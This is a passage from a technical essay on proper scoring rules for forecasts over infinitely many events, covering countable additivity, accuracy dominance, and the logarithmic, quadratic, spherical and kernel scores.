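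A similar pair exists for every countable list of events A₁, A₂, and so on. Infinitely many whole numbers are in A₁ or infinitely many are outside it, so we can keep an infinite group entirely on one side. From that group we keep an infinite group entirely on one side of A₂, and so on down the list. Then we pick a number b₁ from the first group, a larger number b₂ from the second, and so on. From bₙ onwards, all the chosen numbers are on the same side of Aₙ. A fair lottery over b₁, b₃, b₅ and so on therefore agrees with one over b₂, b₄, b₆ and so on about every listed event. If we add an event that separates these two lotteries, the same construction produces a new pair for the longer list.

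The remaining pairs of beliefs need not matter in practice. The list could include every set of whole numbers whose membership a computer program can decide, because there are only countably many programs. Two beliefs that agree on that list can differ only on events that no program can decide.

### What the weights cost

A bigger practical problem is that the rule gives forecasters almost no reason to think carefully about events late in the list. Suppose a designer pays a forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty. A forecaster who is certain that the 20th event will occur, but reports that it is impossible, loses about a tenth of a cent on average. The rule is still strictly proper, but few people would spend a minute thinking about that event.

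Weights that shrink more slowly help somewhat. The weights 1/(n(n + 1)) also add up to 1, and with them the same lie about the 20th event costs $2.38. But the cost is back to a tenth of a cent by the 1,000th event. No choice of weights can avoid this, because if they add up to 1, fewer than 100 events can have a weight above one hundredth.

The designer could instead draw one event at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and apply the full quadratic penalty to that event alone. If the draw is independent of the outcome, every report has the same expected penalty as before. This avoids payments of a fraction of a cent, but a late event is still very unlikely to be drawn.

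The order of the list is also arbitrary, and it can affect which of two inaccurate forecasters does better. Suppose one forecaster is off by 0.1 on the first event and another is off by 0.2 on the fifth, and both are otherwise right. With weights 1/2ⁿ, their errors add 0.005 and 0.00125 to their expected penalties, so the second forecaster does better. If we swap the two events in the list, the errors add about 0.0003 and 0.02, and the first forecaster does better. Honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty under both orders, so strict propriety gives no reason to prefer either, and the designer has to decide which questions matter most and put them first.

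### The dispute over countable additivity

Limiting the probabilities excludes beliefs such as the fair lottery, which forecasters can keep if the questions are limited instead. Excluding these beliefs is a loss if a reasonable person could hold them, as de Finetti thought.

His opponents rely mainly on the betting argument about promising a dollar on every ticket. The philosopher Jon Williamson made this argument precise in 1999. As Easwaran explains in *Why Countable Additivity?*, Williamson allows only bets whose total price is finite. On a countable set of alternatives, a person then avoids a sure loss only if their probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

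De Finetti replied that a collection of fair bets need not be fair as a whole. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, he accepted the assumption that fair bets are jointly fair as a good approximation for small bets, and the argument for finite additivity needs at most three of them. He thought that extending the assumption to infinitely many bets begs the question. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, responds that a standard objection to betting arguments of this kind overlooks the difference between several kinds of convergence. That difference matters for the lottery because the believer in the fair lottery still expects to lose nothing after any finite number of promises. The sure loss appears only in the infinite total, which does not converge uniformly.

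Scoring rules give de Finetti some support here. Schervish and colleagues replaced the bets on single tickets with weighted quadratic penalties and found that no rival report does better in every outcome than giving every ticket probability zero. Compared with all zeros, a report that gives each ticket n probability qₙ adds a fixed amount, Σ wₙqₙ², to the penalty and subtracts 2wₘqₘ when ticket m wins. The subtracted term shrinks towards zero for later tickets, so the rival's penalty is higher when a late enough ticket wins. If the fixed amount is infinite, the rival's penalty is higher whichever ticket wins. Unlike the bettor, who could have avoided the loss by not betting, a forecaster has to report something.

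Williamson's argument also seems to prove too much. Easwaran points out that it works equally well for uncountably many alternatives, and so rules out any forecast that gives probability 0 to every exact temperature. Critics have concluded that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop. Easwaran answers with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's suggestion to assume only that people accept bets strictly in their favour. In the lottery, we could pay the believer a bonus of 1/3 of a dollar for the first promise, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. The bonuses total 50 cents, and the believer still loses 50 cents for certain. With uncountably many bets, the bonuses would add up to infinity, because any uncountable collection of positive amounts does. The weighted scoring rule is limited to countable lists for the same reason.

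Easwaran's second argument does not involve betting. If two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, it seems absurd that every ticket could have a better chance in one than in the other. Yet every ticket has a better chance under the geometric distribution than in the fair lottery. Easwaran concludes that the fair lottery does not describe a genuine probability. A follower of de Finetti can reply that the principle is compelling for finite lotteries because the tickets' chances always have the same total. The two sides disagree about whether that also holds for infinite lotteries.

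The hardest case for de Finetti comes from the mathematician Lester Dubins. A forecaster is about to see a whole number drawn from either a fair lottery or the geometric distribution, and gives each source a probability of 1/2. Every whole number has probability 0 under the fair lottery and a positive probability under the geometric distribution, so the forecaster will become certain of the geometric source whatever number appears. The forecaster knows this in advance but still gives that source a probability of only 1/2.

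Schervish and colleagues turned this case into scores. The forecaster reports a probability for the geometric source before seeing the number and another one afterwards, and receives a quadratic penalty for each:

| Reports before and after | Penalty if the source is geometric | Penalty if it is the fair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75, then 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The second pair of reports does better by 0.125 whatever happens. Every belief that is finitely but not countably additive has some case like this. But if the weights make the penalty for the second report shrink quickly enough as the number grows, no alternative is guaranteed to do better by any fixed amount. Shrinking weights can therefore hide the problem as well as make an infinite sum finite.

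De Finetti replied that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability, argued in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) that de Finetti's reasons were compelling and the paradox was only apparent. But Howson's posthumous *Beyond Finite Additivity* calls de Finetti's reply disingenuous and treats the case as a genuine inconsistency.

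Howson's remedy is weaker than countable additivity. It requires only that if each event in a sequence has probability 1, so does the event that they all occur, because someone who is certain of some premises should also be certain of what follows from them. This rule excludes the fair lottery, where each statement of the form "ticket n loses" would have probability 1, although they cannot all be true. It also excludes Dubins's case. Howson left open whether to require countable additivity as well. He conceded that even countably additive probabilities can behave in similarly strange ways when there are uncountably many possible observations.

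Others take less absolute positions. Bartha would drop countable additivity for de Finetti's lottery but keep it in most applications. Savage did not require it in his theory of rational choice, but Liu (2019) argues in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism* that Savage's reason was inconclusive.

### Whether the lack of a rule is a reason

Pruss's suggestion of requiring countable additivity makes sense as a convention for forecasting contests, since there is little point in inviting reports that no scoring rule can reward properly. It is much weaker as an argument about what people may reasonably believe, because a belief can be reasonable even if nobody can design a payment that would reveal it.

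Countable additivity is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a strictly proper rule to exist. The example with one coin per instant shows that it isn't sufficient. A second example shows that it isn't necessary, even when every set of whole numbers counts as an event. The class in this example consists of one particular fair lottery L, all the countably additive probabilities, and all mixtures of the two. The probabilities of the single numbers determine the whole belief, because the amount by which their sum falls short of 1 is the share of L. The rule with weights 1/2ⁿ is therefore strictly proper for this class, even though L is not countably additive.

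Howson's weaker requirement does not make a strictly proper rule possible either. An equal mixture of the geometric distribution and a 0-or-1 report that gives every finite set probability 0 meets the requirement, because every number has a positive probability and so only the set of all numbers has probability 1. There are as many such mixtures as there are free ultrafilters, which is too many for any strictly proper rule that covers all sets of whole numbers.

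## Checking whether the rule also penalises incoherent reports

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster with coherent beliefs gets the best expected score only by reporting them. A designer may also want the rule to penalise incoherent reports, such as a 60 percent chance of rain together with a 60 percent chance of no rain. A system that answers related questions separately can easily give both answers.

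A rule can be strictly proper among coherent reports and still reward incoherent ones. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. As Nielsen points out, a report that gives every event a probability of 1 receives the lowest possible penalty in every outcome. Anyone who uses this rule has to reject such reports or rescale them before scoring.

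The quadratic rule doesn't need this precaution when there are finitely many questions. With infinitely many, it can make some coherent reports score worse than a rival report in every outcome.

### The guarantee for finitely many questions

A forecaster who gives 60 percent to both rain and no rain receives a quadratic penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or not. Reporting 50 percent for each gives a penalty of 0.50 either way, so the incoherent report's penalty is always 0.02 higher. This is called accuracy dominance, in which one report does better than another in every outcome.

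De Finetti proved that under the quadratic rule every incoherent report is dominated by some coherent one. We can picture each report as a point in space and each outcome as a corner, where every event has probability 0 or 1. The coherent reports fill the region spanned by the corners. For any point outside that region, the nearest point in the region is closer to every corner. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to sums of other continuous, strictly proper rules for single events. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proved it without requiring the rule to be a sum, and Nielsen found a different proof at about the same time.

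Nielsen's method also gives the size of the saving. Let c be an incoherent report. Every coherent forecaster expects a positive regret from submitting c, and some belief p makes this regret as small as possible. Call the smallest regret D. Now move p a small step towards certainty that a particular outcome y will occur. The regret of c changes roughly in proportion to

S(c, y) − S(p, y) − D,

which can't be negative, because D was already the minimum. So the penalty for p in outcome y is lower than the penalty for c by at least D, and the same reasoning applies to every other outcome. In the rain example, p is 50 percent for each event and D is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is exactly the saving.

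Under a proper rule, no rival report can have a lower penalty than a coherent report in every outcome. If one did, someone who believed the coherent report would expect a lower penalty from the rival, and the rule would not be proper. The argument assumes that the expected penalty is finite.

### Two coherent reports that lose in every outcome

Kelley and Neth's *Accuracy and Infinity* gives two examples in which that assumption fails. In both, the outcome is a non-negative whole number and the penalty is the unweighted sum of squared errors.

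In the first example, the questions are whether the number is at most 0, at most 1, at most 2 and so on. A forecaster who believes the lottery is fair gives each of these events a probability of 0. If the number turns out to be 10, "at most N" is true for every N from 10 upwards, so the forecaster makes infinitely many errors of size 1. The penalty is infinite, as it would be for any other number. A rival forecaster is certain, for no reason, that the number is 7. If it is 10, the rival is wrong only about "at most 7", "at most 8" and "at most 9", for a penalty of 3. The rival's penalty is finite whatever the number is, so the rival does better in every outcome.

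Countable additivity does not prevent this. In the second example, the questions are whether the number is at least 0, at least 1 and so on, and the forecaster gives "at least N" a probability of 1/√(N + 1). The number N itself then has probability 1/√(N + 1) − 1/√(N + 2), and these probabilities add up to 1. Kelley and Neth imagine that they match our best physical theory of how much energy a particle collision emits. But if the number is n, every event "at least N" with N above n is false, and the squared errors on those events are

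1/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 3) + 1/(n + 4) + ...

This is the harmonic series without its first terms, so its sum grows without limit. The penalty is again infinite in every outcome, and a baseless guess scores better than the physicist.

What matters is how fast the probabilities shrink. For "at least N" questions, a result in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* implies that no rival dominates a countably additive report whose squared probabilities have a finite sum. The probabilities 1/(N + 1) pass this test. However, someone who believes them expects an infinite penalty from every report, honest or not, because the number itself has an infinite expected value. Honesty is then never a sure loss, but the rule gives no reason to prefer it. (Heavy-tailed forecasts cause similar trouble under the continuous ranked probability score, which a later section covers.)

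### Equal weights on larger sets of questions

The problem gets worse if the questions include every finite set of outcomes. Kelley and Neth call such a collection rich. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the number is 1 or 2 and gives each probability 1/2. Infinitely many finite sets contain 1 but not 2, and the honest report gives each of these sets probability 1/2. Each of these answers adds 1/4 to the penalty whichever of the two numbers comes up, so even this ordinary belief has an infinite penalty.

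Their theorem covers every countable rich collection and every rule that adds up errors event by event with weights that never fall below some positive number. Under such a rule, no report has a finite penalty in more than one outcome. To keep the penalty finite if outcome 1 occurs, a report must give probabilities approaching 1 to the infinitely many events that contain outcome 1 but not outcome 2. If outcome 2 occurs instead, almost all of those probabilities are nearly as wrong as possible, so the penalty is infinite.

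No report on a rich collection therefore beats another in every outcome, since two infinite penalties tie. This leaves incoherent reports undominated, along with coherent ones. If we use weak dominance instead, a rival needs only to do at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. But then the only undominated reports are those that put all their probability on a single outcome.

Kelley and Neth present this as a dilemma for philosophers who think both that any coherent starting belief is permissible and that no one should hold a belief that another dominates. The designer of a scoring rule has an easier choice, because they can change both the weights and the questions.

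### Changing the weights or the questions

The shrinking weights from the previous section keep every penalty finite. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* cites an unpublished theorem by Sean Walsh that covers any countable list of events with weights 1/2ⁿ. By this theorem, each incoherent report is dominated by some coherent report, and no coherent report is even weakly dominated by any other report.

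The other option is to keep equal weights and ask about fewer events. Kelley proved that the full result holds for a countably infinite partition, a list of events of which exactly one occurs, such as "the number is n" for every n. Coherent probabilities on a partition add up to at most 1, so their quadratic penalty never exceeds 2.

Half of the finite result still holds on every countable list, at least for rules with bounded penalties on single events. Kelley proved that for each incoherent report, some coherent report weakly dominates it, and does better in every outcome if the incoherent report's penalty is finite in every outcome. A critic can reply that this doesn't count against incoherence if another report dominates the coherent one, which Kelley's theorem does not rule out.

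Kelley's method also explains why the fair lottery is dominated on these questions. Its probabilities describe an outcome that isn't in the outcome space, one in which the number is larger than every whole number. Suppose we add that outcome. All the events "at most N" are false in it, so the report that gives them probability 0 is exactly right and has a penalty of 0. Every other report has a larger penalty there, so the fair lottery is no longer dominated.

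Schervish and colleagues give a more general test, which covers forecasts of quantities as well as events. No rival dominates a countable set of coherent forecasts if the forecaster's expected total absolute error and expected total penalty are both finite and, roughly, none of the rules used to score the separate forecasts becomes extremely sensitive over a tiny range of values. Without the last condition, they constructed a case in which halving every coherent forecast lowers the total penalty by more than 1.5 in every outcome.

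Kelley and Neth object to the restriction to partitions because it seems odd to forbid people from having beliefs about other events. This is a reasonable objection to a rule for believing, but a much weaker one to a contest, where the organiser can ask only for the probabilities of single numbers and calculate the rest. Calculating them matters because a rule that scores only the single numbers doesn't penalise a forecaster who reports 0.3 for "1", 0.3 for "2" and 0.9 instead of 0.6 for "1 or 2".

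### Asking less of the rule

Nielsen keeps all the questions but weakens strict propriety to the quasi-strict version described earlier, which lets coherent reports tie with one another. He also requires expected penalties to vary continuously across coherent reports, and the penalty for each coherent report to stay below some ceiling. Under these conditions, both halves of the finite result hold on every outcome space, even if every set of outcomes counts as an event. The ceiling excludes the infinite penalties in Kelley and Neth's examples, but Nielsen admits that he needs it for the proof and has no principled defence of it.

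Worthwhile rules that meet the conditions are hard to find. The all-or-nothing rule described earlier qualifies, but it only separates coherent reports from incoherent ones. Pruss gave Nielsen a less trivial example. It picks two outcomes, say the numbers 1 and 2, and scores coherent reports only on the four events that those two outcomes can form. Incoherent reports get a penalty of 2 in all outcomes but one. Two coherent forecasters who agree about 1 and 2 but disagree about every other number receive the same penalties. Nielsen says that constructing more natural examples is a difficult mathematical problem that he had not fully resolved.

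Both of these rules in effect check whether a report is coherent and penalise it if it isn't. A grader may have good reasons to add such a penalty, but the penalty can't explain what is wrong with incoherence, since the rule treats incoherent reports as worse from the start. Kelley adds that an argument for quasi-strict propriety must not also support strict propriety, which no rule can satisfy in these cases. In 2023 Kelley knew of no argument that supported the first without also supporting the second.

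Strictly proper rules often exist for countably additive probabilities, but Pruss found in 2022 that in many of these cases some of them give no dominance argument against incoherence. We can construct one for the positive whole numbers. Every countably additive report is scored with the quadratic rule for single numbers, using the weights 1/2ⁿ. Every other report, coherent or not, gets a penalty of 1/2ᵐ when the outcome is m.

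Someone with a countably additive belief p then expects a regret of Σ p(n)²/2ⁿ from any of those other reports. This is always positive, so the rule is strictly proper for countably additive beliefs. But a countably additive report r beats the others at m only if

2r(m)/2ᵐ > Σ r(n)²/2ⁿ.

The right-hand side is a fixed positive number, while the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as m grows. So r does worse once m is large enough, and nothing dominates the incoherent reports. A forecaster with belief p still expects to do worse by submitting an incoherent report, because p gives large numbers little probability. This construction would fail with finitely many outcomes, because m could not grow without limit.

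### Scoring parts of a report, or differences between reports

Schervish and colleagues proved in 2009 that a report on any number of questions is coherent exactly when no rival dominates any finite part of it. An incoherent report is therefore always dominated on some finite part, so we could ignore infinite totals. Kelley and Neth doubt that this is enough, because a report can be defective as a whole even if every finite part is fine. They also see no reason to look only at the finite parts.

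Kelley's later proposal answers the second point. It compares reports on every set of questions, finite or infinite, that has a legitimate measure of accuracy. A rival counts against a report if it beats the report in every outcome on one such set and the report does not weakly dominate the rival on any other. If every legitimate measure is strictly proper, and the usual argument works for finite sets, a report loses by this standard exactly when it is incoherent. The proof starts with a finite group of conflicting answers, replaces them with a coherent group that dominates them, and extends that group to a coherent report on everything.

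Kelley argues that if no legitimate measure covers the whole report, we can only judge its accuracy in parts. I find no gap in the mathematics, but judging in parts gives up the single total that a contest needs to compare any two forecasters.

Park and Jung, in *Infinite Opinion Sets and Relative Accuracy*, suggest comparing two reports event by event and adding up the differences in penalty. Suppose that every event on an infinite list occurs. One forecaster gave the first event probability 1 and the rest 0, and another gave the first two events probability 1 and the rest 0. Both have infinite total quadratic penalties, but they differ only on the second event, where the second forecaster's penalty is lower by 1. Adding up the differences therefore correctly ranks the second forecaster as more accurate.

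This method breaks ties between infinite penalties, but the coherent reports in Kelley and Neth's examples still score worse. There the honest forecaster's penalty is infinite and the guesser's is finite, so the differences sum to infinity against the honest forecaster. Park and Jung prove that their ranking agrees with the ordinary one unless both penalties are infinite. The differences may also have no sum. If one forecaster is completely wrong on every odd-numbered question and another on every even-numbered one, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

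They also warn that a rule that works well as a penalty can fail as a reward. With finitely many questions, awarding half a point minus the squared error on each question ranks reports the same way as penalising the squared error. On an infinite partition, this reward can't distinguish between coherent reports, because nearly all the events are false and nearly all the probabilities are close to 0, so every coherent report earns an infinite total.

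### Scoring an unending stream of questions

No one grades infinitely many answers, and the quadratic rule's guarantee holds for any finite number of questions. But the infinite examples are still relevant, because as related questions accumulate, an honest forecaster can become more likely to have a higher total penalty than a guesser. Suppose a forecaster honestly reports the probabilities 1/√(N + 1) for "at least N", and a guesser claims to be certain that the number is 0. After the questions for N = 1 to 1,000, the guesser has the lower penalty if the number is 6 or less, which the honest forecaster considers 65 percent likely. After a million questions, the guesser has the lower penalty if the number is 19 or less, which the honest forecaster considers 78 percent likely.

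The honest forecaster still has the lower expected penalty, because the guesser incurs a heavy penalty when the number is large. But adding thresholds makes the guesser increasingly likely to receive the lower actual penalty, even though all the questions concern the same number.

Dividing the total by the number of questions does not help. In this example both averages tend to zero, and more generally a finite number of mistakes does not change a long-run average. Park and Jung reject averaging for the same reason.

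A designer should therefore decide before the stream begins how much each question can contribute to the total score. If the questions concern one unknown number, asking for a single distribution over its values is better than continuing to add thresholds. Otherwise, shrinking weights preserve the guarantee, but late inconsistencies, like late errors, then incur almost no penalty.

Checking for incoherence directly is more effective. The grader can put logically related questions in the same finite batch, weight them equally, and reject or correct answers that conflict. Under the quadratic rule, replacing an incoherent batch of answers with the nearest coherent one lowers the penalty in every outcome. This check can miss conflicts between batches, so the grader also has to compare new answers with old ones. Even if no conflicts have appeared so far, the next answer may create one.

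## Choosing a rule when the outcomes can be listed

If the outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every admissible belief is countably additive, a report needs only one probability per outcome. The best-known strictly proper rules here are the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Metaculus uses the logarithmic rule and Good Judgment Open the quadratic one, while the spherical rule comes from psychology. The three rules apply to different sets of beliefs and penalize the same mistake very differently.

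### Three rules and their regrets

In the table, p is the belief, r is the report, and ‖r‖ is the report's length, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities.

| Rule | Penalty when k occurs | Regret | Countably additive beliefs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln r(k) | Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/r(k)) | Those with finite entropy |
| Quadratic | 1 − 2r(k) + Σ r(j)² | Σ (p(k) − r(k))² | All |
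| Spherical | 1 − r(k)/‖r‖ | ‖p‖ − Σ p(k)r(k)/‖r‖ | All |

The logarithmic regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The logarithmic penalty depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and the logarithmic rule is essentially the only differentiable proper rule with this property.

The quadratic rule's regret is the same squared distance as with three outcomes. The rule needs no shrinking weights, because the squared probabilities of the listed outcomes never add up to more than 1.

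By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ p(k)r(k) is at most ‖p‖ × ‖r‖, with equality only if p and r are proportional, so the spherical regret is never negative. Because p and r both add up to 1, they are proportional only if they are equal, so the regret is zero only when the report is honest. The spherical score is undefined for a fair lottery over all whole numbers, because it divides by the report's length, and a report of all zeros has length 0.

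Suppose a forecaster believes the geometric distribution with probabilities 1/2ᵏ but reports 2/3ᵏ, which gives the number 1 too much probability. The regret is ln(9/8) (about 0.118) under the logarithmic rule, 1/30 under the quadratic rule, and about 0.012 under the spherical rule. These numbers are not directly comparable, because a designer can multiply any rule by a positive constant without changing which report is best.

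More importantly, the rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose outcome 1 has a 99 percent chance and outcome 2 has a 1 percent chance. One forecaster claims to be certain of outcome 1, and another reports 90 and 10 percent. The first does better under the quadratic rule, with a regret of 0.0002 against 0.0162, but worse under the logarithmic rule, with an infinite regret against 0.07. The rules can disagree even about perfectly calibrated forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) constructs two such series in which one does at least as well as the other under the quadratic rule but worse under the spherical rule.

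### Where the logarithmic rule stops being strict

Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is the entropy of the belief, Σ p(k) ln(1/p(k)). Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, relate entropy to codes. If we give each outcome its own string of 0s and 1s, their lengths correspond, up to a constant factor, to the logarithmic penalties of some report. The entropy is then roughly the shortest possible average length of a message announcing the outcome.

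For some beliefs, every code has an infinite average length. Let p(k) = 1/(Lk ln² k) for k = 2, 3, 4, ..., where L ≈ 2.11 makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Differential Shannon and Rényi entropies revisited* (2025) splits the penalty for honestly reporting p, −ln p(k), into ln L + ln k + 2 ln ln k. The ln k term contributes Σ 1/(Lk ln k) to the expected penalty, which is infinite because this sum diverges.

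The belief looks ordinary, with a probability of nearly one half on the number 2 and a total of about 3.4 percent on numbers above a million. But its tail shrinks so slowly that numbers above 10¹⁰⁰ still have a total probability of 0.2 percent. The infinite sum also grows slowly, with all the numbers between a million and 10¹⁰⁰ adding only about 1.3 to it, so a simulation would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

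No other report does any better. Because ln x is never more than x − 1, the honest report's expected penalty over the first K outcomes exceeds that of any other report r by at most

Σ p(k) ln(r(k)/p(k)) ≤ Σ (r(k) − p(k)) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over those K outcomes. The honest total grows without limit as K grows, so the total for r must do the same. A forecaster with this belief expects an infinite penalty from reporting it, from reporting the geometric distribution, and from claiming to be certain that the number is 7. The rule is still proper for this belief, but not strictly proper.

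Baccetti and Visser (2012), in *Infinite Shannon entropy*, give a test for such beliefs. If we sort the outcomes from most to least probable and now let k be an outcome's place in the list, the entropy is finite exactly when the average of ln k is finite, or equivalently, when the average number of digits in k is finite. The entropy is finite for every belief about whole numbers with a finite mean, and also for some with an infinite mean, such as the one with probabilities 1/(k(k + 1)).

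Most familiar distributions have finite entropy, but a small doubt is enough to make a belief's entropy infinite. If someone with an ordinary belief allows a one-in-a-million chance that the heavy-tailed distribution above is the right one, the resulting mixture has infinite entropy.

The usual remedy is to exclude these beliefs from the admissible class. Ovcharov (2018), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, requires the expected score to be finite for every combination of admissible belief and report. Ovcharov meets this requirement for the logarithmic rule on continuous quantities by admitting only distributions whose tails lie between two power laws.

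The restriction is easy to forget. *Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a data release helps an attacker predict confidential data. It omits the restriction, stating that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper for all discrete distributions, meaning those that put all their probability on a list of outcomes. The heavy-tailed belief is a counterexample to this claim.

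Their proof has two cases. If the report gives probability 0 to something the forecaster considers possible, its expected penalty is infinite, and they assume the honest report's is smaller. Otherwise, they use Gibbs' inequality, by which no report has a lower expected logarithmic penalty than the honest one, and assume that no other report matches it. Both steps fail if the honest report's expected penalty is infinite. The proposition is correct for beliefs with finite entropy, which is enough for the paper's results about differential privacy, a widely used mathematical standard for data releases. Those results involve beliefs about only two possible datasets, and such beliefs have entropy of at most ln 2.

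### Scoring against a reference forecast

We can cover some beliefs with infinite entropy by scoring each report against a fixed reference forecast w. When k occurs, the penalty is

ln w(k) − ln r(k).

A report that gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the reference does earns a negative penalty, which is a reward.

Adding a term that depends only on the outcome usually has no effect on incentives, because the forecaster cannot influence it. Here it matters because it cancels the large penalties outcome by outcome, before the forecaster takes the average. For a forecaster with belief p, the expected penalty of report r becomes

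Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/r(k)) − Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/w(k)).

The first sum is the regret, which is zero only if r equals p. The second sum does not depend on the report. The rule is therefore strictly proper for all beliefs that make the second sum finite, which are those with a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference.

For example, the reference could give the number 1 a probability of one half and divide the other half among the remaining numbers k in proportion to 1/(k ln² k). The rule then covers the heavy-tailed belief, every belief whose probabilities never exceed some fixed multiple of the reference's, and every belief under which the average number of digits is finite.

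No reference covers every belief. A reference's probabilities must shrink towards zero along the list, so we can find a first outcome to which it gives at most e⁻², a second to which it gives at most e⁻⁴, a third at most e⁻⁸ and so on. Suppose a forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to Σ p(k) ln(1/w(k)), so that sum is infinite. The belief's entropy is only 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so its divergence from the reference is infinite. This forecaster expects an infinite reward for the honest report, but also for some dishonest ones, such as an even mixture of the honest report and any other. The ordinary logarithmic rule covers this belief, so using a reference can exclude some beliefs that the ordinary rule covers, even as it adds others.

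A forecaster could also compare two reports by averaging the difference between their penalties. The average difference between any other report r and the honest report p is Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/r(k)), which is positive for every countably additive belief, even if the entropy is infinite. This is close to Park and Jung's method of ranking reports by differences. The forecaster then has a reason to prefer honesty without a reference, but the expected penalty can still be infinite.

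### What a false report costs

Strict propriety guarantees that a false report has positive regret, but the regret may be too small to matter. The table shows the regret for three false reports by a forecaster who considers n outcomes equally likely and all others impossible.

| False report | n | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for the n possible outcomes and n impossible ones | 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
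| | 1,000,000 | 0.693 | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 |
| Equal probabilities for n impossible outcomes | 1,000 | Infinite | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 0.000002 | 0.001 |
| Certainty of one impossible outcome | 1,000 | Infinite | 1.001 | 0.032 |
| | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 1.000001 | 0.001 |

In the second case, the belief and the report have no outcomes in common. Each of the 2n outcomes involved adds 1/n² to the quadratic regret, for a total of 2/n. Because there is no overlap, the spherical regret is the length of the belief vector, 1/√n. If each unit of regret costs $1,000, a forecaster who names the wrong million outcomes loses a fifth of a cent under the quadratic rule and $1 under the spherical rule.

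The quadratic regret is so small because the rule gives every widely spread report a penalty close to 1. The honest report's penalty is 1 − 1/n, and the false report's is 1 + 1/n. The rule penalizes false certainty far more, so it still deters people from exaggerating their confidence.

The spherical rule gives forecasters little incentive to report widely spread beliefs honestly. Regret, the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting, cannot exceed the length (Euclidean norm) of the forecaster's true probability vector. If a forecaster believes a million outcomes are equally likely, that length is 0.001, so no report can lower their expected score by more than 0.001, even one that claims certainty in an outcome they believe is impossible.

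The logarithmic regret does not approach zero as n grows. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at least half the square of Σ |p(k) − r(k)|, the total absolute difference between belief and report. For the first false report in the table, that difference is 1 for every n, so the regret is at least 0.5.

### Rules that recognise similar outcomes

The quadratic rule treats all wrong answers alike, so a forecaster who is certain of 500 gets the same penalty whether the number turns out to be 501 or 9,000. Kernel scores can give credit for near misses. A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, y) that measures how similar two outcomes are. It must also be positive definite, meaning that for any outcomes x₁, x₂, ... and any numbers a₁, a₂, ..., the sum of aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. The kernel score is

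S(r, y) = ½ ΣΣ r(x)r(x′)K(x, x′) − Σ r(x)K(x, y).

The last sum is the average similarity between the actual outcome and a random draw from the report. The double sum is the average similarity between two independent draws from the report, and it penalizes a narrow report more than a broad one.

If K is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for different ones, the kernel score is half the quadratic penalty, minus a constant. The earlier rule with shrinking weights is also equivalent to a kernel score, in which the similarity of two outcomes is the total weight of the listed events that contain both. The logarithmic and spherical rules are not kernel scores, because their regrets can change when belief and report are swapped. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, under mild conditions kernel scores are the only proper rules with a symmetric regret, apart from changes that don't affect incentives.

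*Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (Steinwart and Ziegel, 2017) shows that the regret is half the squared kernel distance between belief and report. This distance is zero if the two have the same average similarity to every outcome. A kernel score is therefore strictly proper exactly when no two different distributions share all these averages. Machine learning researchers call a bounded kernel with this property "characteristic".

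When there are infinitely many outcomes, even a characteristic kernel can put very different distributions close together. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that, for every such kernel, we can find two distributions that don't overlap but whose kernel distance is as small as we like. Similar pairs exist near every belief. For any belief and any δ up to 2, we can find two distributions that are each within total absolute difference δ of the belief and differ from each other by δ, but whose kernel distance is as small as we like.

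For listed outcomes, a short argument shows why. Suppose K(x, x) is never more than 1. Take any 2n outcomes, pair them up, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into group A, with the other going into group B. Let one belief make all outcomes in A equally likely, and let another do the same for B. The squared kernel distance between these beliefs has one term for each pair, plus cross terms between different pairs. The cross terms average to zero because the coin tosses make each one equally likely to be added or subtracted. The other n terms are at most 4/n² each, so the squared distance is at most 4/n on average. Regret is half the squared distance, so at least one way of dividing the outcomes gives a regret of 2/n or less.

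So other kernel scores share the weakness that the table shows in the quadratic rule. A designer can choose a kernel that separates even numbers from odd ones, but any set of two million outcomes can still be divided into two groups that the score barely distinguishes.

This may not matter if the kernel reflects what users of the forecast care about. Suppose one forecaster gives equal probabilities to all even attendance figures between 10,000 and 12,000, and another does the same for the odd figures. Their forecasts do not overlap, but a caterer would order the same amount of food with either one. The problem is more serious if the outcomes are unrelated, like lottery tickets. A forecaster who learns that the winner is among a particular million tickets knows something valuable, but the score gives almost no incentive to report it.

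### Bounded or unbounded penalties

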